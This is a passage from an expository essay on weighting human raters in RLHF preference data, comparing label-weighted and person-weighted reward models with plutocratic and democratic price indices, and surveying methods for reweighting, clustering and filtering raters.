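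The consistency measure also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme with how much they vary in general, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones could appear inconsistent. The filter may have removed careful judges along with careless ones, so the 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters but not that the filtered verdicts are better.

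### Missing identities and working conditions

PRISM and HelpSteer2 can't show whether frequent and occasional raters would disagree about the same response, because each PRISM conversation has only one participant and HelpSteer2 was released without annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues later published HelpSteer2's individual annotations, including pairs that the original release had dropped because of high disagreement. Unless an identifier links each person's labels, these annotations show only how often annotators disagreed.

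According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), RLHF datasets typically include the prompt, the responses, the rater's choice and often the time of that choice. Rater identities are not reliably available, and records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing.

Those records could help explain a gap between label weighting and person weighting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer, and may change it in the same direction for many raters who share those conditions. This is a hypothesis, and they point out that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking responses. If it is right, long hours of labeling may change how people judge, so a frequent rater's labels could differ from an occasional rater's even if the two had the same tastes when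 rested.

### Votes from product users

Some labels come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no incentive to choose carefully. A company also cannot control what users ask or require them to label the same pair twice, so it is hard to separate differences in taste from differences in prompts or attention.

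Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \frac12\right).$$

A user who clicks at random has an attentiveness of 0 and chooses the stronger model half the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their pattern of choices, and the company trains only on labels from users it classifies as attentive.

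This kind of filter can favour frequent users. Cai and Li suggest, for example, accepting a user only when the probability that they are attentive is at least 95%. Suppose 80% of users are attentive, and attentive users choose the stronger model about 74% of the time and casual users about 55%. A user with 50 labels who chose the stronger model 37 times would pass with a probability of 99.5%. A user with only five labels would fail even after choosing the stronger model every time, because the probability would be 94.6%, and their labels would get no weight however careful they were.

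Cai and Li's experiments could not reveal this problem because the users were simulated, and in most experiments each of the 400 users gave 50 labels. Cai and Li also kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness instead of applying the 95% rule. They trained language models with direct preference optimization and measured how often the trained models beat the original. With UltraFeedback prompts, filtering raised this win rate from 63% to 67% for one mix of users and from 58% to 64% for another. With HelpSteer3 prompts, it rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%.

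The simulation also gave all attentive users the same preferences, taken from a single reward model. Real users may prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter or more direct. A user who chose the stronger model only 52% of the time would have an estimated attentiveness of about 0.08 when $\mu$ is 0.74, whether they were careless or had unusual taste. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for the prompts when the stronger model's win rate varies between users. Without such a correction, the filter removes people who disagree with the majority about which model is better.

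Careful users can also reward answers for agreeing with them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. When users rate answers to their own prompts, they are the user whose views are matched. Filtering out inattentive users would not remove this preference, since a person can read both answers closely and still choose the one that agrees with them.

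## Arguments over which weights are right

In a passage quoted by Ley, the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1888 that there are "as many kinds of averages as there are purposes". He compared some disputes over price averages to a billiards player who makes a good stroke and thinks he has scored off an opponent at chess.

Economists largely agree on which price index suits which purpose. Plutocratic weights are right for removing inflation from total spending. Suppose the two households that spend 900 and 100 keep buying exactly the same things after food prices rise by 10%. Their joint spending rises from 1,000 to 1,014. Dividing by the plutocratic index, 1.014, gives 1,000 again, which correctly shows no change in real consumption. Dividing by the democratic index, 1.030, gives 984, which wrongly shows a fall of 1.6%.

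The National Research Council panel recommends plutocratic weights for measuring real gross domestic product, and thinks they are probably closer to what the tax system needs. It prefers democratic weights for most other purposes, including tracking real median incomes and raising social security payments. In *Measuring Inflation as Households See It*, Astin and Leyland (2023) divide the uses in nearly the same way, and add that the public will not trust an index that doesn't match its experience. Their earlier proposal was the starting point for the UK's Household Costs Indices.

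The wrong average can harm poor households. When prices rise fastest for them, a plutocratic index understates their inflation, so benefits linked to it rise too little when they can least afford the shortfall. For example, benefits linked to the official Spanish index would have risen slightly too much in 1993 and slightly too little in 1994.

A reward model has no agreed purpose of this kind. It could be meant to improve the average interaction, to serve the average user, or to serve everyone the language model affects. Suppose the ten raters are users who give labels in proportion to how often they use the language model. If it always gives the longer answer, it gives the preferred length in 72% of conversations. Averaged over users, the figure is 48%, and eight of the ten prefer the shorter answer in most of their conversations. Neither figure includes people outside the conversation,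 such as the patients of a doctor who consults the language model.

Statistical offices can sometimes avoid the choice by publishing several indices. Hong Kong has separate ones for the bottom 50% of the population by spending, the next 30% and the next 10%. In 2000, these indices fell by 2.8%, 3.8% and 4.5% respectively. A developer can similarly adapt a language model to different users. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for still wanting one policy for everybody: the user's type is often unknown, and on some questions a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

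### Counting every label equally

If raters share one truth and are equally accurate, label weighting gives the most precise estimate. This argument fails wherever raters want different things.

A second argument for counting labels equally holds even when people disagree. If every conversation matters equally, and each person's share of the labels equals their share of conversations, then the label-weighted win rate is the share of conversations in which the user would prefer the response, so a developer who wants as many satisfactory conversations as possible should count labels equally.

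Both premises are open to doubt. One user may ask for fifty rewrites of an email, and another may ask once about chest pain. Counting conversations equally gives the email requests fifty times as much weight as the question about chest pain. A defender can reply that the developer should weight conversations by their stakes, but pairwise choices contain little information about stakes.

The premise about shares of conversations is false for paid annotators, whose label counts depend on their working hours. For users, whether it holds depends on who agrees to vote. Suppose the two frequent users have 80% of the conversations but answer one request for feedback in ten, while the others answer one in five. The frequent users then supply 67% of the labels, and the longer response's win rate is 67% instead of 72%. A developer who knows how often each user answers can correct this by dividing each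 label's weight by that user's answer rate.

How much people use a model also depends on how well it suits them. The eight occasional users may use it rarely because they find its answers too long. If so, weighting by usage favours the people the previous model already suited, and each round of training could drive away more of the others.

### Counting every rater equally

The case for person weighting starts from the idea that preferences matter because they belong to people. An annotator who works forty hours deserves more pay than one who works two, but not more say in how a language model should talk to everyone else. If nothing else distinguishes the raters' claims, they should count equally.

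Shirali and colleagues take a similar view of average rewards, arguing that unequal weights on people require strong justification and are rare in practice. Developers may rarely choose unequal weights deliberately, but implicit weights can be very unequal, as they were among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

The main objection to equal weights is that the raters are not the public. Equal weights give each of ten contractors a tenth of the influence, although nobody chose them to each represent a tenth of any population. Equal weights can even make the reward less representative. If 70% of the public's choices would favour the longer response, the label-weighted figure of 72% is much closer than the person-weighted 48%.

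The right weights depend largely on why the raters' preferences count. If annotators' only role is to estimate what other people want, fairness between annotators doesn't matter, and the developer should choose whatever weights give the best estimate. The argument for equal weights is stronger for users, because they have to live with the result.

Person weighting has a practical defence even for annotators. Under label weighting, the outcome depends heavily on the tastes of the two people who happened to label the most. If a developer knows nothing about how the raters differ from the public, spreading influence over all ten makes a badly unrepresentative result less likely.

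### Matching a stated population

A developer can instead name the population that the model should serve and weight the raters to match it. This works only if the developer knows the population's composition and the raters in each group resemble the group's other members.

Suppose the two frequent raters are programmers and the other eight are not, and that programmers make up 30% of the company's customers but 5% of the public. If the raters are weighted to match the customers, the longer response has a win rate of 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. If they are weighted to match the public, its win rate falls to 42%, and the shorter response is preferred.

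The result also depends on which groups the developer uses for weighting. Suppose the developer weights the raters to match the public by age, and each of two age groups contains one programmer and four other raters. Both groups then have a win rate of 48%, so no correction for age can change the result. The weighted sample would match the public by age, but its proportion of programmers would still be four times that of the public.

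Critics may reasonably ask why the developer should make these choices. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with everyone an AI system will affect, and note that small children and non-human animals may need other people to represent them. When asking everyone is impractical, a developer could select a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the people affected elect representatives or delegate their say to others. These procedures can settle who represents a population, but someone must still decide who belongs to that population.

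This objection applies to the alternatives too. A developer who counts all labels or all raters equally has also chosen a population, the people who happened to take part, without saying so. If the developer states the population, other people can at least dispute it. Conitzer and colleagues also expect wider participation to make people more willing to accept the system, much as Astin and Leyland want an index that households recognise.

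### Trusting careful raters more

Some raters know more than others or take more care. If a question has a right answer and raters err independently, Bayes' rule gives the best weight for each vote. A rater who is right with probability $c$ should have a weight of $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one careful rater should outweigh five careless ones who all vote the other way. Someone who is right half the time should have a weight of zero.

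It is hard to measure which raters are right. A common shortcut is to check how often each rater agrees with the others. In the ten-rater example, most raters favour the shorter response, so a developer who counts people would treat it as correct. The two frequent raters choose it only 20% of the time, so the formula would give each of them a weight of −1.39, and every vote they cast for the longer response would count as evidence for the shorter one. A developer who counts labels would treat the longer response as correct, because it wins 72% of them, and would give negative weights to the other eight raters. The supposed measure of reliability thus depends on whether the developer has already chosen label weighting or person weighting.

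A developer can avoid this circularity by testing raters without relying on agreement. Showing a rater the same pair twice tests consistency, but a rater with weak preferences can look careless. If choices are independent, the frequent raters would repeat their choice 68% of the time and the occasional ones 52%, even if all ten were equally attentive. Questions with known answers are a better test of care and knowledge, though passing them gives a rater no special authority on matters of taste.

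Reliability weights are therefore most defensible for labels about facts, provided that developers measure reliability on similar facts. Even for these labels, accuracy is not a reason to rely on a few experts. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy", the use of voting to settle factual questions, and argue that a more diverse group is less likely to miss something important. The formula above also assumes that people make errors independently. Five experts with the same training may make the same mistake, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

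### Putting the worst-off first

Any average can sacrifice a small group if the gain to everyone else is large enough. One alternative is to judge each response by how well it serves the person it serves worst, and choose the response that does best on that measure. The moral premise is that people who fare badly have the strongest claim to an improvement. But the developer must also know who fares badly, and cannot learn this from people's choices between responses.

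In the divided population described earlier, 25% of raters prefer A to B by 4 units and 75% prefer B to A by 1. The values below all produce the same choices, because adding a constant to all of one group's values doesn't change its preferences.

| | Value of A (minority, majority) | Value of B (minority, majority) | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie |
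| Add 1 for the majority | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | A |
| Add 1 for the minority | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | B |

The average favours A by 0.25 in every row, but the worst-off rule gives three different answers. No amount of preference data can show which row is right.

A developer could compare losses instead. Each group's loss is the value of its favourite response minus the value of the one it gets, so the added constants cancel. Under B the minority loses 4, and under A the majority loses 1, so minimising the largest loss selects A. This still assumes that one unit means the same for both groups. The ranking of A and B also depends on which other responses are available. Suppose the majority values a third response, C, at 10 and the minority values it at 0. The largest loss is now 10 under A and 9 under B, so B ranks above A even though neither group has changed its view of A or B.

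Minimising the largest loss can also give a tiny group a veto. If 1% of users would each lose 2 units from a direct answer and the other 99% would each lose 1.5 units from an evasive one, the rule selects the evasive answer, and it would do so even if the group were only one user in a million.

A less extreme rule gives extra weight to people who fare badly without giving them all of it. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, describes a family of such rules from the economist Anthony Atkinson. With $u_i$ for person $i$'s well-being and $M$ people, social welfare is

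$$W_q = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i u_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \le 1,\; q \ne 0.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the plain average. As $q$ falls, low values count for more, until the result depends only on the worst-off person.

Suppose one response gives 10% of people a well-being of 1 and everyone else 4, while another gives the 10% a well-being of 4 and everyone else 3. The first response has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.1. The two tie at 3.08 when $q = -1$, and the second wins at lower values of $q$. If the minority were only 1% of people, the second response would not win until $q$ fell below about −3.8. A group's size still matters under this rule, so a small group has no automatic veto.

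But someone has to choose $q$. According to Diewert, the lack of agreement on its value is one reason statistical agencies have largely not produced measures of social welfare. The formula also needs levels of well-being on a common scale. Diewert obtains one by assuming that all households have identical preferences. That assumption would not help with a reward model, where the weights matter because people's preferences differ.

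### What theory settles

Shirali and colleagues turn the problem with the worst-off rule into a general result. They consider any formula that combines different types of user's rewards for a response into a single score, and require it to lead to the same trained model for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. Under mild conditions, only an affine formula meets this requirement:

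$$f(y) = a + \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y).$$

Here $r_i(y)$ is the reward that type $i$ assigns to response $y$, the $w_i$ are fixed weights, and $a$ is a constant that affects nothing.

The proof starts from the fact that choices reveal only differences in reward, so each type's rewards could all be higher or lower by any constant. The difference in score between two responses must not depend on these constants. With enough possible responses, the score must therefore change at a constant rate with each type's reward. The worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, both fail this requirement.

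The proposition as stated requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same. That is too weak, because the cube of a weighted sum would also satisfy it. The proof uses a stronger requirement, that differences in score stay the same. This is also the requirement that matters for training, since the language model responds to the size of reward differences as well as their order.

The result also covers only formulas that score a response using that response's rewards alone. As Shirali and colleagues note, this excludes the Borda score, which depends on the other responses in the comparison set. It also excludes the rule of minimising the largest loss, for the same reason. Both are well defined once the set of responses is fixed, but changing that set can reverse their rankings.

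The theorem does not specify which weights to use. In the ten-rater example, the average reward difference between the longer and the shorter response is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 0.41 = 1.03 with label weights, and 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.41 = −0.05 with equal weights. Both sets of weights satisfy the theorem, but they rank the two responses in opposite orders. A negative weight would also satisfy it, even though it would reward the model for displeasing someone.

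Pollak (1981) made a similar point earlier in price theory. *The social cost of living index* bases a group's index on a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a society by its members' well-being. The investigator has to state this function, including its judgements about distribution. Market demand data are enough to construct the index only in two special cases, one of which is a society that already distributes spending in the way that ranks highest under its welfare function.

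Plutocratic weights can be justified without ranking one household's interests against another's. Diewert defines an aggregate index as the total cost of keeping every household at its own level of well-being at the new prices, divided by the total cost at the old prices. This index has plutocratic weights. In the food example, nobody loses if each household receives exactly the amount by which its own costs rose. A reward model has no equivalent, because a user who dislikes long answers isn't compensated when the model learns to give them.

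If everyone must receive the same percentage increase, some people can lose. In *Price Index Aggregation*, Fisher (2005) argues that the choice of weights then depends on value judgements about the distribution of income, and that neither the plutocratic nor the democratic index is satisfactory except in very special circumstances. Ley describes an earlier version of the argument. Fisher supposes that prices change slightly and finds the smallest total spending that keeps social welfare constant without changing how spending is distributed. Either index is justified only if households can be treated exactly as one consumer, or if the planner considers the existing distribution optimal. The democratic index also requires that distribution to be equal, in which case the two indices are the same.

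A short calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Let $v_h$ be the social value of an extra dollar for household $h$. If every budget rises by the same small percentage, the gain to each household is worth $v_h x^h$ times that percentage, while the loss from higher prices is worth $v_h x^h$ times the household's own inflation rate. Total gains equal total losses when the increase matches the index

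$$I = \frac{\sum_h v_h x^h I^h}{\sum_h v_h x^h}.$$

This is the plutocratic index if a dollar is worth the same to every household, as it would be under an optimal distribution, where moving a dollar from one household to another could not improve matters. It is the democratic index if a dollar's value is inversely proportional to a household's spending, so that a dollar is worth nine times as much to the household that spends 100 as to the one that spends 900. This calculation does not require households to spend equal amounts, so Fisher's stricter condition on the democratic index seems to depend on how compensation is paid. Spending would have to be equal if every household received the same number of dollars instead of the same percentage.

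The economist Charles Manski argues that social welfare functions should be explicit and should reflect the real variety of people's preferences, including their concern for how others fare. A rater with such concerns might choose a cautious medical answer because it is safer for other readers, even if they would prefer a blunt one for themselves. A developer who then gives extra weight to vulnerable readers may be counting the same concern twice.

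### Weights between the two poles

Weights can also fall between the plutocratic and democratic extremes. Muellbauer's family of indices gives each household a weight proportional to $(x^h)^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses aversion to inequality. In the formula above, this means valuing a household's dollar in proportion to $(x^h)^{-\alpha}$. Replacing spending with label counts gives each rater $i$ a weight of $n_i^{1-\alpha}$.

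| $\alpha$ | Inflation, two households | Frequent raters' share of the weight | Win rate of the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plutocratic) | 1.4% | 80% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 33% | 53% |
| 1 (democratic) | 3.0% | 20% | 48% |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, each rater's weight is the square root of the number of labels they gave. A frequent rater gives 16 times as many labels as an occasional one but has only 4 times the weight, so the two frequent raters together have the same weight as the other eight. The longer response wins 60% of the time. In this example, it stays ahead until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.9, which is close to full person weighting.

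An index with $\alpha = 0.5$ need not remove half the plutocratic gap. In Ley's figures for Spain from 1993 to 1997, such an index differed from the official one by about a third to a half of the full gap, depending on the year.

For households, $\alpha$ should be higher the faster the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. This reasoning does not carry over to paid annotators, because label counts do not measure well-being, so for them the square root is just a compromise. The reasoning fits users somewhat better. If a good answer matters less to someone in their four-hundredth conversation than in their first, a developer could give frequent users more weight than occasional ones, but less than in proportion to their use.

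Distributional judgements can also enter a price index through the weights on goods. In *Democratic, Plutocratic and Social Weights in Price Indexes*, Liberati makes each good's weight depend on both its share of total consumption and how that consumption is distributed across households. A developer could weight the attributes of responses in a similar way, for example by giving more weight to clarity if the people who most need it supply few labels. This would make the value judgement easier to see, but the developer would have to know who benefits from each attribute.

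### Who counts as one

Equal weighting also requires choosing a unit to weight equally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics summarises the democratic index as "one household, one vote", and Martin uses "household" for any basic unit that can be assumed to make its economic decisions jointly. The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of weights. In the earlier example with four people in the larger-spending household and one in the other, counting people instead of households lowered measured inflation from 3.0% to 1.8%.

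A weighting can also fall between counting households equally and counting people equally. A family of four does not need four homes, so a household's costs grow more slowly than its size. Economists adjust for this with equivalence scales. In one version that Ley discusses, a household's weight is its number of members raised to a power between 0 and 1. With the square root, the family of four counts as two, and inflation in the example is 2.3%. For Spain in 1994, the gap between the official index and the alternative was −0.080 points with households counted equally, −0.052 with the square root and −0.034 with people counted equally. The UK's Household Costs Indices also adjust for household size, according to Astin and Leyland.

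Developers who collect feedback from users usually see accounts, which correspond only roughly to people. A family may share one account, a company may have one for a thousand employees, and one person may have separate accounts for home and work. Suppose each of the two frequent raters in the example had split their 400 labels equally among four accounts. Counting accounts equally would then give the longer response a win rate of 60% instead of 48%, even though the people and their labels were the same.

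The reasoning behind equivalence scales does not apply to shared accounts. Family members can share a kitchen, but a short answer that suits one member may not suit another who prefers long ones. If the aim is to serve the average user, a family of four behind one account should count as four people. However, a developer may not be able to tell them apart, and asking for proof of identity would reduce privacy and discourage some people from participating.

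Groups are another possible unit. Giving programmers as a group the same total weight as everyone else combined would protect them from being outvoted, but if they make up 5% of the population, each programmer would count 19 times as much as anybody else. That may be defensible if the group has a special stake in the question, such as how the model explains code. On most other questions, it is hard to see why belonging to a small group should give someone a larger say. Every person also belongs to many groups, most of which nobody has counted.

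## Ways to change the weights and what they cost

The simplest way to give raters equal weight is to collect the same number of labels from each, on the same mix of pairs, as Lerner and colleagues did. This works for paid annotators, whose work the developer assigns, but not for users, who choose when to vote.

A developer whose raters supplied unequal numbers of labels can impose quotas afterwards by discarding some of the labels. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They kept only the five workers with the most labels and gave them equal weight by sampling 5,373 labels from each, the number that the least active of the five had supplied. In the running example, keeping all ten raters would mean using 25 labels from each and discarding three-quarters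 of the data.

Dividing each label's loss by its rater's label count keeps all the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{person}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k\in i}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k,y_{k,c})-r_\theta(x_k,y_{k,r})\big).$$

The inner sum divided by $n_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss, and each of the $M$ raters contributes one such average. A developer can get the same effect without explicit weights by drawing a rater at random at each training step, then one of that rater's labels. The weights also work in direct preference optimization. The developer has to apply them before any majority vote, because a merged label combines several raters' judgments.

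Weighting raters equally causes a problem when some have given very few labels. In a dataset that averages 100 labels per rater, the label from a rater who gave only one would count 100 times as much as the average label, and a large reward model might memorise it. Developers can cap the weights, but a cap moves the result partway back towards weighting labels equally.

### The cost in precision

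Let $v$ be the variance of a rater's labels around that rater's own win rate, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true win rates across raters. Assume that $v$ is the same for everyone and that label counts are unrelated to taste, so that both weightings estimate the same average. With $N$ labels in total, the variances of the two estimates are

$$\text{label: } \frac{v}{N}+\tau^2\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{N}\Big)^2, \qquad \text{person: } \frac{v}{M^2}\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{\tau^2}{M}.$$

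| | Variance from noisy labels | Variance from which raters took part |
|---|---|---|
| Label weighting, all 1,000 labels | 0.00100 $v$ | 0.325 $\tau^2$ |
| Person weighting, all 1,000 labels | 0.00325 $v$ | 0.100 $\tau^2$ |
| 25 labels kept from each rater | 0.00400 $v$ | 0.100 $\tau^2$ |
| 100 labels collected from each rater | 0.00100 $v$ | 0.100 $\tau^2$ |

If all raters agree, $\tau^2$ is zero and person weighting has 3.25 times the variance of label weighting. Person weighting has the lower variance once $\tau^2$ exceeds 1% of $v$, which takes only a little disagreement. For win rates near 50%, $v$ is about 0.25, so the threshold is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between raters, as when most people's true win rates lie between 40% and 60%.

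Quotas set before collection do best on both counts. Their drawback is that the developer has to recruit ten people who will each give 100 labels.

When raters give different numbers of labels, the most precise weights are proportional to $1/(\tau^2 + v/n_i)$, which falls between label weighting and person weighting. At the 1% threshold, a frequent rater should get 4 times the weight of an occasional one, which happens to match the square-root compromise from the previous section. The variance is then 0.0031 $v$, compared with 0.0043 $v$ for either label or person weighting. As raters disagree more, the most precise weights become closer to equal.

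None of this can settle the choice in the ten-rater example, because label counts there are related to taste. The win rates of 72% and 48% therefore estimate different quantities, and more precision doesn't help if we are estimating the wrong one. The assumption of equal within-rater variance is also only roughly true, since $v$ is 0.16 for the frequent raters and 0.24 for the others.

### Matching a population

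To match a stated population, a developer weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the raters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated annotators who marked tweets as offensive or not. Half of the simulated population was quick to see offence and half was slow. Each tweet had three quick annotators and six slow ones, so the weights were 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 and 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. Only the 2:1 ratio between the weights matters, so the researchers copied each quick annotator's label once.

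The copies add no information. By Kish's formula, nine labels with these weights are about as precise as eight equally weighted ones, so little precision is lost. Classifiers trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of annotators who would call a tweet offensive about as well as classifiers trained on a representative pool, however far apart the two types were. Without the adjustment, the error increased as the types grew further apart.

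Accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly changed, because reweighting usually shifts a probability without moving it past 50%. A reward model is more sensitive, since training responds to the size of a reward difference and not just its sign. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the adjustment did not help on the full set of tweets, but it showed signs of helping on the ambiguous ones. The test also favoured the method, because the simulation made group membership the only systematic source of disagreement and assumed that the developer knew who belonged to which group.

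*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes the two standard procedures for weighting by several characteristics, as used in Korean election polls. Cell weighting treats every combination of sex, age group and region as a separate group, and fails if a combination has no respondents. Raking adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic at a time, repeating until all the totals match. Neither procedure corrects for differences within a cell. The paper cites a simulation of Korean polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias, because those characteristics explained little of how people voted.

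*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its survey to match people who use AI rather than the whole public, since AI users are younger and better educated than other adults. Suppose 40% of adults are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates use AI. Graduates would then be 57% of users, but a developer who matched raters to all adults would give them only 40% of the weight.

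Some researchers deliberately depart from population shares. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a language model to predict survey answers for each demographic group, and compares weighting the groups by population, equally, and inversely. The inverse weights are proportional to one minus a group's population share, so groups with 60%, 30% and 10% of the population get 20%, 35% and 45% of the weight.

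A developer can also set the weights by supplying examples of the judgments they want. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* uses a small set of trusted comparisons to learn a weight for each label. The procedure trains a reward model, calculates how the loss on the trusted set would have changed if each label had counted slightly more, adjusts the weights, and repeats. With about 156,000 votes by Arena users and a trusted set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons, it reduced the loss on unseen comparisons in those subjects by 15%. Much of what those comparisons test has a right answer. If the trusted set instead recorded one group's taste in tone or length, the procedure would raise the weight of everyone who shared that taste. The choice of trusted set therefore determines whose preferences count most.

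### Types of rater

Demographic groups may be a poor guide to taste, so a developer can group raters by their labels instead. In Park and colleagues' clustering method, the developer chooses how many reward models to train, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's labels, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats. More clusters fit individuals better but leave fewer labels for each model. With two clusters and a Llama 3 model, the method predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled reward model. But all five raters in that test had thousands of labels, so the result is weak evidence that the method works for raters with only 25 labels.

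The developer can then average the clusters' rewards into one. This recovers some of the preference intensity lost in pooling, but strong preferences are hard to measure from choices. If the strong minority in the earlier example, a quarter of raters, picks A in 99 of 100 comparisons instead of 98, its estimated preference rises from 3.9 to 4.6, and that one label raises the average by 0.18.

Clustering does not remove the need for weights. The two types in the ten-rater example have reward differences of +1.39 and −0.41. Counting the types equally gives +0.49, which favours the longer response, while counting the people in them gives −0.05. Park and colleagues also consider a family of formulas that runs from the average to the lowest reward:

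$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i(y)}\Big).$$

It approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. Except at the average, these formulas have the same problem as the worst-off rule, because they depend on constants that cannot be inferred from choices.

Low-rank reward models replace separate clusters with a few shared reward functions. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, so with five functions, five numbers describe each rater. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits the shared functions once on a large dataset and keeps them fixed, so adding a rater only requires estimating that rater's numbers. Ten comparisons can be enough for this, according to earlier work that Freedman cites.

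Freedman combines raters' reward models by voting instead of averaging their rewards. When the system is in use, a language model generates several responses, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and an instant-runoff vote selects one. Freedman chose this voting rule because adding a near-copy of a response does not change the result. Each juror has one vote, so selecting the jury sets the weights. In tests with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change outcomes substantially.

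Label weighting remains only in the loss that fits the shared functions. This loss counts every label equally, so frequent raters have the most influence on which differences in taste the functions can express. If only occasional raters care about warmth, the functions may not capture it, and no later choice of jury can add it. Dividing each rater's loss by their label count when fitting the functions would reduce the problem.

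### Correcting how raters use a scale

When raters give scores instead of choosing between responses, they also differ in how they use the scale. If one rater scores everything between 40 and 60 and another uses the full range from 0 to 100, averaging their scores gives the second rater five times the influence on which response ranks higher. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates a correction for each rater.

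The method starts with a shared reward model and fits a straight line from its reward to each rater's scores. The slope shows how much a rater's score changes per unit of reward, and the offset is the rater's baseline. A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so the method pulls each slope and offset towards the population's value. For the slope $a_i$,

$$a_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_i\, a_i + (1-\omega_i)\,a_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau_a^2}{\tau_a^2 + V_i},$$

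where $\tau_a^2$ is the variance of true slopes between raters and $V_i$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate, which falls as the number of scores rises. If $\tau_a^2$ were 1% of the variance of a slope estimated from a single score, someone with 400 scores would keep 80% of their own estimate and someone with 25 would keep 20%.

Among 1,394 participants in PRISM, fitting a separate line for each person with shrinkage, rather than one line for everybody, reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100 (8.6%). Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the reduction with shrinkage was 9.7%. The method needs about five scores per person to beat the common line, and does worse than the common line with around three.

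The gain matters less for the weights in a reward model than it seems to. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, but an offset cancels out when the same rater compares two responses. The correction left the share of pairs ranked correctly at 68.3%, because a linear adjustment with a positive slope never changes the order of responses. The shared reward model is also trained on pooled labels, so the correction doesn't remove any imbalance in it.

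Shrinkage adds its own imbalance because it pulls people with few scores hardest. It pulls them towards a population slope that weights raters by the precision of their estimates, which depends largely on how many scores they gave. Predictions improved for 71.9% of participants and got worse for 28.1%. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual raters matter to a decision. Demographic weights would be a poor substitute. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender was reliably linked to the correction, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

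### Weights from agreement or consistency

Other methods aim to remove bad labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and assume that the recorded label has probability

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice. A weight of 1 means trusting the label, 0.5 means ignoring it, and 0 means reversing it. Training begins in the ordinary way. The method then finds labels that the model strongly contradicts, lowers their weights, trains again and repeats, while labels that the model agrees with keep a weight of exactly 1.

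The method works well against random errors. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset, ordinary training produced a language model that won 34.5% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels. Training with reliability weights raised this to 55.1%. However, only a quarter to a half of the labels the method gave less weight were ones the researchers had reversed.

Despite the name, these weights measure agreement with the model, not a person's reliability. The method uses no rater identities, so it cannot tell a mistake from a settled preference and could discount a consistent minority. The label-weighted reward in the ten-rater example contradicts 20% of the frequent raters' labels and 60% of the occasional raters'. If the contradictions were strong enough for the method to ignore those labels, all the remaining labels would favour the longer response. In their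 proofs, Luo and colleagues assume that the first fit already points in the right direction, and they note that a minority of reversed labels can break this assumption if the reversals depend on features of the responses. Reversals caused by differences in taste do depend on such features.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly aims to reduce the influence of minority preferences, though it acknowledges that these include subjective judgements as well as mistakes.

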